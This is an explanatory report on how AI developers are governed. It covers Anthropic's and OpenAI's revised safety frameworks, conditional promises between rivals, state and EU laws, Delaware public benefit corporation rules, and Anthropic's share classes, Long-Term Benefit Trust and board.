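Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the old rules discouraged honest risk assessment, because staff had a strong reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold if admitting it had could force a ruinous pause.

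Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and preferred an honest statement to a promise it would break. But they thought the change weakened Anthropic's ability to warn others of danger. Pausing is a believable warning because it requires a sacrifice, and they thought a report that admits high risk while defending a release would not have the same effect. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deployed models above a certain level of ability.

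Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted that the old promise was unworkable but argued that people had relied on it and that Anthropic had broken it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told him that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had once dismissed a critic by writing that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move.

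Another Anthropic researcher, Sam Bowman, replied that the company had misjudged how much governments would do by 2026, and that its new commitments still had "some heft". Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. That is a fair legal defence, but a weaker answer to people who took jobs there, or stopped criticising the company, because its employees had told them it would pause.

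Anthropic says it met ASL-3 with a reasonable burden on the business, and it rewrote the policy, dropping the promise, before reaching the levels where it expected the burden to be much greater. The policy seems to have made Anthropic work harder on protections that were manageable for the business, but there is no evidence that it could have made the company stop.

### OpenAI's framework and its safety cases

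OpenAI's policy has changed in a similar way. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, ruled out releasing any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI replaced this rule with two thresholds, High and Critical. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

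In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the framework, after a security breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and as its Astra model approached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold. This means that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). As intended, the designation obliged the company to add stronger safeguards.

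Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and regulators of aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

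A safety case is more flexible than a fixed list of protections, which is also why Anthropic now prefers arguments to lists. But a nuclear operator must convince a regulator that its safety case is good enough, whereas OpenAI mainly judges its own. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, partly from a secure site at the company. The assessors can publish findings, but OpenAI did not give them a veto over releases.

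### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional promise binds a company only if its competitors do something too. Anthropic's revised policy contains three.

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
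- If every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- If a rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic judges whether each condition holds. The first promise stops applying if the race is close, and the second if even one competitor is careless.

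Anthropic takes a similar position on "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models advance. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others do, but will accept the other measures only if they apply across the industry.

OpenAI's leaders made a comparable offer on 30 November 2026. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. The proposal leaves open the exact threshold and how a company would pass the check (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026), so it does not yet contain a promise that OpenAI could break.

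OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to measure progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Better models have lower perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

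Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. That seems a serious problem, because a company could stay within the limit while building a more dangerous system.

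A company has a good reason to offer only conditional promises. Suppose two AI companies would each make $10 billion next year if both raced ahead and $8 billion if both slowed down, and each thinks the extra safety is worth more than $2 billion. If only one slows down, it makes $3 billion, its rival makes $15 billion and the world is hardly safer. Neither will slow down alone, but both would rather slow down together than race. Each could still make an extra $7 billion by agreeing and then cheating, so they need someone to check, which is why outside evaluators matter so much to these proposals.

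A company may also have a less flattering reason to make a conditional promise. It gets credit at once but has to do nothing unless the condition is met, which it may think unlikely. Competition law is another obstacle, as the subscribers' lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development shows. One sign of a sincere offer is that the company works to bring the condition about, for instance by lobbying for a law that would bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less of this than its own argument implied it should.

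### How well companies kept their promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. These included testing their models for dangers before release, protecting unreleased model weights, helping users recognise AI-generated content and letting outsiders report flaws. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed two months later, and Apple joined in July 2024.

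In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues broke each commitment into specific criteria, searched for public evidence that each company had met them, and scored each company by the percentage it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight about 45%.

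Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, but a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe to potential thieves. A company can also score well by publishing a policy that it ignores. Some commitments suited certain signatories badly, because not all of them were building the most advanced models. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much companies disclosed than of how safely they behaved. Still, the companies had made these promises publicly to a government, and two years later, for about half of the promises, nobody outside the companies could confirm that they had been kept.

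In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a newer assessment, the *AI Safety Index*. Independent experts graded eight companies, and none did better than a C+. The grades cover safety practices as a whole, so they do not show which promises the companies kept.

### Laws that make companies follow their own policies

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue. That is not much money for these companies. Anthropic's revenue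 for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

Under SB 53, the company still writes its own safety framework. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission. So the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

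The law also may not cover everything in a company's voluntary policy. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and EU law, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models OpenAI has released, but covers models used only by its staff only "in some cases". A company that broke a promise made only in its voluntary policy might not violate its legal duty to follow its framework, although SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

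Vague drafting can also weaken the duty. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that because OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards in case the model acted against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule to cover only models that could also work independently for long periods.

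New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not their own policies mention them. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that requires them to write a safety framework, carry it out and send each update to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, 3% would be about $2 billion.

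## The public benefit corporation: the duty, its enforcement and the way out

The duties of a public benefit corporation (PBC) are harder to remove than a safety policy, which a board can rewrite on its own. State law requires directors to weigh the public benefit named in the company's charter alongside shareholders' financial interests, and the board cannot change that benefit without a shareholder vote.

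Maryland passed the first US law for such companies in 2010. B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies for their social and environmental records, had lobbied for it and drafted a model law for other states. Delaware passed its own version in 2013, and 42 states had some form of the law by the end of 2023. Delaware's law matters most here because every PBC that had traded on a US exchange by then was a Delaware company (Dammann, 2024, *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*).

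### The named benefit

The *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of the Delaware Code sets out the rules in eight short sections. Section 362 requires a PBC to identify one or more specific public benefits in its charter. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. It can be artistic, medical, scientific, technological or almost anything else, so supporting opera or making AI safer could qualify.

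In practice, the benefits are often not very specific. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2021) examined the charters of 14 PBCs: the four that were then publicly traded and ten private ones that had raised large sums from venture capitalists. They found most purpose clauses too vague to enforce, or even to use as a check on what the company did. Veeva Systems, for example, aims to help make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs. Vital Farms, which sells eggs, lists "bringing joy to our customers" among its public benefits.

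They also criticised the insurer Lemonade for its stated aim of becoming the world's most loved insurance company, and asked whose love it wanted. This seems a little unfair, because the charter clause they reprint is more specific. It commits the company to insurance products "where charitable giving is a core feature". Shareholders can at least look up how much Lemonade gives, which was $631,000 in 2019, or about 1% of revenue.

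They considered only one of the 14 clauses objectively measurable. MPower Financing, a student lender, gave its purpose as "Lending to Students of Low-Income Backgrounds", and anyone with access to its records could count the loans. Anthropic's purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, is much closer to Veeva's.

A measurable purpose can go out of date. Anthropic found its safety thresholds hard to apply within three years of writing them, but it could change them without asking shareholders. If it had put a particular biology test in its charter in 2021, it might now have a legal duty to pass a test that no longer measured anything useful.

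### The balancing duty

Section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's named public benefit. It does not rank or weight them. According to Cooley GO, a law firm's guide for start-ups, lawyers generally accept that a PBC can follow a strategy that puts financial growth first.

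Fisch and Davidoff Solomon use Kickstarter, a crowdfunding company, to show how hard it is to judge the balance. Kickstarter is a PBC that supports the arts and says it is committed to fighting inequality. It also opposed its employees' effort to form a union, which they approved by 46 votes to 37. There is no common measure for weighing grants for artists against opposition to a union.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may help groups other than shareholders only to the extent that this serves shareholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). But Dammann points out that directors can usually satisfy this rule just by stating that the help will benefit shareholders in the long run. The PBC form therefore adds fairly little freedom for everyday decisions.

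The duty is also easy to satisfy. Under section 365(b), directors meet it if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbour.

Suppose Anthropic's safety staff warn the board that a new model could help criminals break into hospital computers, and its sales staff warn that a two-month delay would cost $4 billion. The directors read both reports and argue for a day before deciding. Whether they release the model or delay it, a shareholder who challenged the decision in court would very probably lose, because the directors informed themselves and sensible people at other AI companies make similar choices.

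The duty therefore protects directors who want to spend money on the public benefit, but puts little pressure on directors who don't. It has most force against a board that never looked at the relevant information. If the directors had released the model without asking for the safety results, a shareholder could argue that the decision was uninformed, so a careful company will make sure its minutes record a discussion of those results.

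Under section 365(c), a director's shares in a PBC do not by themselves create a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, unless they would also do so in an ordinary company. This largely prevents plaintiffs from arguing that directors have a conflict because they get richer when the company neglects its public benefit. A founder with billions of dollars in shares can therefore vote on whether to delay a profitable model and still count as disinterested.

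### The report every two years

Under section 366, a PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must contain the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and the board's own assessment of how well the company did.

The law does not require the company to get an audit or publish the report. The company's charter or bylaws can add stricter terms, such as annual reports, publication or the use of an outside standard. A publication requirement hardly matters for a listed company, because a document sent to hundreds of thousands of shareholders will not stay private.

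Many smaller companies seem to ignore reporting rules like these. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite one early study that found 8–10% compliance with state requirements, and another in which only one of 697 Nevada benefit corporations had posted its report on its website. Later studies found somewhat higher rates, mostly still below 20%. These figures are probably weak evidence about Anthropic, which has securities lawyers and many people waiting to read its report.

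If a listed company's board states as fact in the report that the company ran a certain safety test on every model, when it did not, investors may also have a claim for a false statement. That risk gives the board a reason to choose objectives it is sure to meet, or to describe them loosely.

### Who can sue

The people a PBC promises to help cannot sue it for failing to help them. Under section 365(b), a person's interest in the named benefit does not give directors a duty to that person. In Dammann's example, a company's charter commits it to economic development in a particular city, but the city cannot sue if the company does nothing for it.

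Anthropic's beneficiary is humanity, so a law that let beneficiaries sue would give about eight billion people a claim, which would be impractical. Delaware could have had a public official enforce the duty, as states do with charities, but it chose to leave enforcement to shareholders.

Under Section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

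Anthropic's listing changed this threshold enormously. In May 2026, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, and 2% of that is $19.3 billion. Only the founders and the largest investors could have come near it, and they had the least need of a lawsuit to get the board's attention. At the IPO price of $83, plaintiffs need

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

That is less than 0.0002% of the company. Many long-serving employees must own more than this, and 241 people with 100 shares each could reach it together.

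Fisch and Davidoff Solomon see the minimum stake required to sue as a serious obstacle, partly because the big funds that could easily meet it have duties to their own investors and are unlikely to sue a company for making too much money. They are probably right about small listed companies. At a company worth more than a trillion dollars, a campaign group could plausibly find enough willing shareholders, so the safe harbour would be a far bigger obstacle than the stake.

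Most of these suits would also have to meet the requirements for derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf. The plaintiffs must normally have owned shares when the board made the decision they are challenging. They must also ask the board to bring the case itself, or show why asking would be pointless.

Plaintiffs who get past all this are unlikely to win damages. A company that neglects its public benefit often saves money, which leaves shareholders with no loss to recover. Delaware also lets companies waive their directors' liability for damages, except for conduct such as disloyalty and bad faith. Under section 365(c), a failure to meet the balancing duty counts as neither unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. All 17 listed PBCs that Dammann could compare with ordinary companies had such a waiver in their charters.

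Some states' laws bar damages when a company strays from its public benefit. Delaware's law does not explicitly bar them, but plaintiffs there could realistically hope for no more than a court order, such as one stopping a decision until the board has properly considered it.

For 13 years nobody knew how a Delaware court would apply these rules. The first decision came in July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), and concerned who should control a company that had run short of cash.

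### Selling the company

The PBC form makes its clearest legal difference when somebody wants to buy the company. Once the directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell control, they must seek the best price reasonably available to shareholders. This rule comes from a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains that the rule conflicts with PBC directors' duty to balance price against other things.

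Elon Musk bought Twitter for about $44 billion in 2022. Suppose a second buyer had offered $40 billion and promised to keep an independent team in charge of moderation. An ordinary board that had decided to sell would have had to take Musk's offer. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have accepted the lower offer because they judged it better for users and public debate.

Gadinis told Ortutay that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's offer, which is probably a little strong as a general rule. Delaware courts have let ordinary boards turn down rich offers and stay independent, as in the 2011 case of Airgas, a gas supplier whose directors thought the bid was too low. Twitter's board would have struggled to argue that Musk's bid was too low, because by Gadinis's account it was far above the valuation from the board's advisers. A PBC's board could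 have argued openly that Musk was the wrong owner.

If Twitter had been a PBC, its board would not have had to reject Musk's offer. The directors could have decided that $44 billion outweighed their doubts and sold the company to him. If they had refused, shareholders who wanted the money could have voted for new directors at the next election.

The 2026 decision settled part of the law. It involved MPower, the student lender with the one measurable purpose clause. According to the law firm Reed Smith, MPower was short of cash in early 2025, and two of its largest lenders took control of it through a new financing, which a special committee of directors had approved. Shareholders sued the committee for breach of duty and the lenders for aiding the breach.

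In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), the judge held that directors of a PBC have no duty to get the highest price when they sell control. He left open whether courts should review such sales more strictly than other decisions, under a test he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny". Fenwick, another law firm, says courts applying that test might ask whether the directors' balancing was reasonable. The judge did not need to define the test because the shareholders accepted that the committee was independent and had no conflict, as Morrison Foerster (2026) notes, and had not alleged enough to overcome the safe harbour. He dismissed the case for good.

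This helps a board that wants to turn down a high bid on principle, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to enforce a public benefit. The judge dismissed the suit based on the written complaint, before the shareholders could demand internal documents or question the directors. A shareholder who accused Anthropic's board of neglecting humanity's interests would probably meet the same defence at the same stage, though shareholders can sometimes use a separate right to inspect company records before they sue.

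Delaware's Supreme Court has not ruled on these questions and could decide them differently. No Delaware court has yet found that a PBC's directors gave the public benefit too little weight.

### Leaving the form

A PBC can become an ordinary company by amending its charter. Unless the charter sets a higher bar, this takes a proposal from the board and a majority of the outstanding votes. Shareholders can also keep PBC status and change the named benefit to one that is easier to achieve, or merge the company into an ordinary one.

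Delaware used to make it harder both to become a PBC and to stop being one. In 2013 an ordinary company needed the approval of 90% of its shares to become a PBC. The state cut this to two thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020. Leaving the form required two thirds until 2020, when that also fell to a simple majority. The original act also gave shareholders who opposed becoming a PBC the right to be paid the value of their shares in cash, as determined by a court. The current law does not include this right. Legislators were at first worried mainly about investors who might end up in a PBC against their will.

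A majority of outstanding votes is harder to reach than a majority of votes cast, because a shareholder who doesn't vote counts as a no. If holders of 70% of the votes take part, the proposal needs about 71% of the votes cast. At the same turnout, a two-thirds requirement would raise that to 95%, which is close to impossible if there is any organised opposition. A supermajority clause is therefore a powerful protection for a company with scattered shareholders. It does less where one holder or group has most of the votes, as the founders do at Anthropic, though Anthropic's charter has its own amendment rules.

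Fisch and Davidoff Solomon argue that directors need not approve a conversion that sacrifices the public benefit for a quick profit, because their duties include that benefit. But this protection is limited because shareholders elect the directors, and a majority that wants to give up public benefit status can usually elect a board that agrees.

Dammann describes how a takeover could end a company's public-benefit commitment. Suppose a PBC earns $400 million a year after spending $100 million on its public benefit, and investors value it at 20 times its earnings, or $8 billion. Without that spending it would earn $500 million and be worth $10 billion. A buyer could pay $9 billion for the company, drop the PBC status, stop the spending and gain $1 billion. A PBC becomes more attractive to such a buyer as it gives up more profit for its mission.

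xAI, Musk's AI company, has already left the form. It began in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, and CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up the status by May 2024. More than a year had passed before the change became widely known. xAI was a private company under Musk's control at the time, so he had few people to persuade and no duty to announce it. A listed company would have to put the proposal to its shareholders in a public document, and journalists would read it.

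In 2021, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon knew of no PBC that had converted back to a conventional corporation, and thought such a conversion unlikely in that political climate. The climate has since become less favorable to companies with social missions.

### What listed PBCs put in their charters

Because the default rules are weak, how much a PBC is constrained depends largely on whether it adds stronger ones. Dammann, a law professor at the University of Texas, collected the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding one shell company with no business of its own. Nine had listed through an IPO, five by merging with a listed shell company and two by listing existing shares directly. The other three were already publicly traded when they became PBCs.

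He had enough financial data to make comparisons for 17 of them. He matched each with 20 ordinary Delaware companies that had similar total assets and had been listed for the same number of years, which gave him 340 matches.

| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Supermajority needed to drop PBC status or change the benefit | 4 of 19 PBCs |
| Dual-class shares, with unequal votes | 9 of 19 PBCs |
| At least one of these two | 11 of 19 PBCs |
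| Any clause that makes it easier for shareholders to sue | None of 19 PBCs |
| Clauses that shield directors from lawsuits, out of 5 types | 2.53 on average, against 2.50 in ordinary companies |
| Clauses that shield the board from shareholder pressure, out of 6 types | 5.06 on average, against 5.00 in ordinary companies |
| B Lab certification, directly or through a subsidiary | 12 of the 17 PBCs still listed at the end of 2023 |

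The first row is the most telling, because 13 of the 15 PBCs that did not protect their purpose with a supermajority used supermajorities to protect other parts of their charters, such as the rules for removing directors. Their lawyers knew how to write such a clause but left the public benefit to a simple majority.

Dual-class shares are more common, and the PBCs used them somewhat more often than the matched companies did, though the difference could be due to chance. These shares usually keep the founders in control, which protects the mission as long as they care about it but also leaves them free to abandon it.

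B Lab's certificate covers only a company's past behavior. A company can let it lapse, as the online marketplace Etsy did two years after its 2015 listing.

Dammann also found that PBCs did not score better on ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the PBCs averaged 0.30 and the matched ordinary companies 0.34, and none of the differences was statistically significant, either overall or in any category. However, he had scores for only nine PBCs and 145 of the matched companies, and with so few PBCs only a very large difference would be statistically significant. The scores also come from each PBC's first year on the market as a PBC, which is early to look for an effect. Many scholars doubt that ESG ratings measure anything meaningful.

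Dammann did find that the PBCs paid lower dividends and carried less debt for their size. He conjectures that they want to keep money free for social goals, but the pattern would also fit companies that want cash to grow.

A PBC was also more likely to have a supermajority clause or dual-class shares if its law firm had worked on earlier PBC listings, by about nine percentage points for each one. Dammann concludes that some charters may be weak because the lawyers were new to PBCs. This is limited evidence, since there were only 19 companies, and Latham & Watkins had worked on seven of the listings, so the pattern may partly reflect that firm's habits.

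Seventeen of the 19 PBCs were still listed at the end of 2023, up from four in early 2021. This appears to be the latest thorough count. Ten of the companies joined the market in 2021, during a boom in new listings, and only one did in 2023. In November 2026 Ortutay named Veeva, Lemonade and the eyewear company Warby Parker among those still listed, and Anthropic listed three days later.

### Whether the law should be stricter

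Fisch and Davidoff Solomon think a listed PBC will behave much like any other company unless the law changes. Its shareholders have the same powers as ordinary shareholders, and nobody else has any. Its share price depends on its earnings, and it pays its executives much as other companies do.

They would start by having each PBC name a purpose that outsiders can measure, such as fewer workplace accidents, and say which goals come first when two conflict. They would also limit conversion back to an ordinary company. They are less sure about enforcement. Making it easier to sue might help, but they admit that shareholder suits have cost a lot and achieved little in other areas, and they would rule out damages so that lawyers have less reason to bring weak cases. Other options include giving employees or other affected groups votes or board seats, or giving enforcement to a public authority,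 though state attorneys general already have that power over charities and seldom use it.

Other scholars have called for compulsory certification, independent social audits or tougher reporting rules. Dammann thinks all such reforms are premature because listed PBCs date only from 2017 and are still experimenting. Sixteen of the 19 used at least one of three devices: a supermajority clause, dual-class shares or B Lab certification. He takes this as a sign that companies are not adopting the form merely to look good.

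He also points out that strong commitments have drawbacks. A company may tie itself to a cause that customers and investors later lose interest in. Directors who are protected from shareholder pressure may use their freedom to grow the company for their own benefit or protect their jobs. Under a supermajority rule, a minority can demand favours in return for letting the company make a change it needs.

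These are fair points, but the figure of 16 out of 19 is less reassuring than Dammann suggests. It includes certificates that a company can let lapse and share structures that depend on what the founders want. Only four of the 19 had made it harder for their shareholders as a whole to vote to remove the purpose. Patience also makes less sense for a company that warns investors its products could contribute to a catastrophe than for one that sells eggs or glasses.

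A company can make a stronger commitment without a change in Delaware law. Sections 365 and 366 allow its charter to treat a failure to balance the required interests as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages, and to require public reports against an outside standard. A company could also promise to pay the legal costs of shareholders who sue to enforce the public benefit, which Dammann thinks Delaware law permits, but none of the 19 had done so.

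## Anthropic's trust, founder share and board

Because the balancing duty is hard to enforce, much at Anthropic depends on who sits on the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, and the seven founders control nearly every other shareholder vote. People who bought shares in the IPO got a claim on the profits but very little power over the company.

### Five classes of share

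Anthropic has five classes of shares, and only Class A trades on Nasdaq. The company sets out each class's rights on the cover of its prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, but 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
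| F | A company owned by the founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Shareholders decide most matters by general vote, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of these votes. Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' voting power, because the Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote.

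The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. The figures MarketWatch reported imply a total of about 7.5 billion Class A shares, so the founders together own roughly 22% of them. That raises their share of general votes from 50.1% to about 61%. If they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will still have about 52%.

The founders vote the Class F share as a group, through a company called the Founder LLC. While all seven remain, any four of them can control it. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). For example, if the founders are deadlocked over a new director and Class A holders vote 70% to 30% in favour, the Class F votes split the same way and the director is elected.

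Anthropic's largest outside investors, Amazon and Google, have almost no votes because they hold Class N shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, before the banks bought their extra shares. The partners that bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the IPO, including Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD and Broadcom, also hold Class N.

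A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake on the market, the buyers would gain votes and other Class A holders would have a smaller share of the vote, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1%. Selling the 846.8 million Class N shares that Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund would have the same effect.

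Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described Class E in September as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, while Popular AI describes it as a vote on specified protections. Class E therefore gives employees no say in ordinary elections, but considerable say over changes to the company's structure.

### The seven board seats

Shareholders elect three directors by general vote, so the founders can fill those seats without anyone else's support. The Trust elects three more on its own. It also nominates the seventh director, but Ortutay reports that the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

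The Trust can nominate four of the seven directors, but it can fill only three of those seats without the committee's agreement. News reports often count all four seats as the Trust's, which is correct only for nominations. A seventh director is fairly secure once seated, because the Trust cannot remove that person on its own either.

Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on the nominating committee, which limits the Trust's power. Anthropic can allow this only because it is a controlled company. It has that status because the Trust elects most of the board, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

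*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists six board members and one empty seat in early October 2026. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the seats filled by common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi held one filled by investors with preferred shares. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, held Trust seats.

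An empty board seat helped the founders because the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tied board vote, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the three Trust directors had opposed the other three, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote.

Some older companies also limit ordinary shareholders' power to elect the board. At the New York Times Company, a class of shares held mostly by a family trust elects about 70% of the directors, and public shareholders elect the rest. The family shares in the company's profits, whereas Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial stake.

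### What the trustees can and cannot do

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 as a purpose trust under Delaware law. A purpose trust holds property for an aim, in this case the same aim as the company's, whereas an ordinary trust holds it for named people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. Nobody can sue on humanity's behalf to enforce the Trust's terms, but Anthropic can, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough shares for long enough.

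The Trust has four trustees and one vacant seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026.

The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. They must tell the board's nominating committee in advance, so the founders can object to a choice but can't veto it. Zinner reports that trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. A trustee who wants to stay therefore needs the support of the other trustees, but not of the people who run the company.

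Ortutay quotes Anthropic as saying it designed the Trust's arrangements to "minimize the LTBT's and the Trustees' exposure to our financial performance". The trustees can't sell the Class T share and don't profit when the company's value rises. Unlike stock options, a fixed fee for their work would fit that aim.

Anthropic must warn the Trust before it takes certain major steps. According to loops, these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of most of the company's shares. The warning gives the trustees time to object, or to replace directors who are about to approve a step the trustees oppose.

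Popular AI notes that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. But Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions. For example, the safety policy gives the Trust a say over risk reports that rely heavily on rivals' conduct, though the board need only consult the Trust before rewriting that policy.

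### The vote that can end the Trust

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent. The Trust's designers called this provision a "failsafe" against trustees who misuse their power. Critics have called it a kill switch, and the legal scholars Fried and Reiter raise this point in a comparison with OpenAI, as reported by Fortune (2026).

For years the public did not know how large the supermajority had to be. loops read the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and found no way for other shareholders to override the Trust. One clause allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share, but only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. So loops concluded that the termination rule must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

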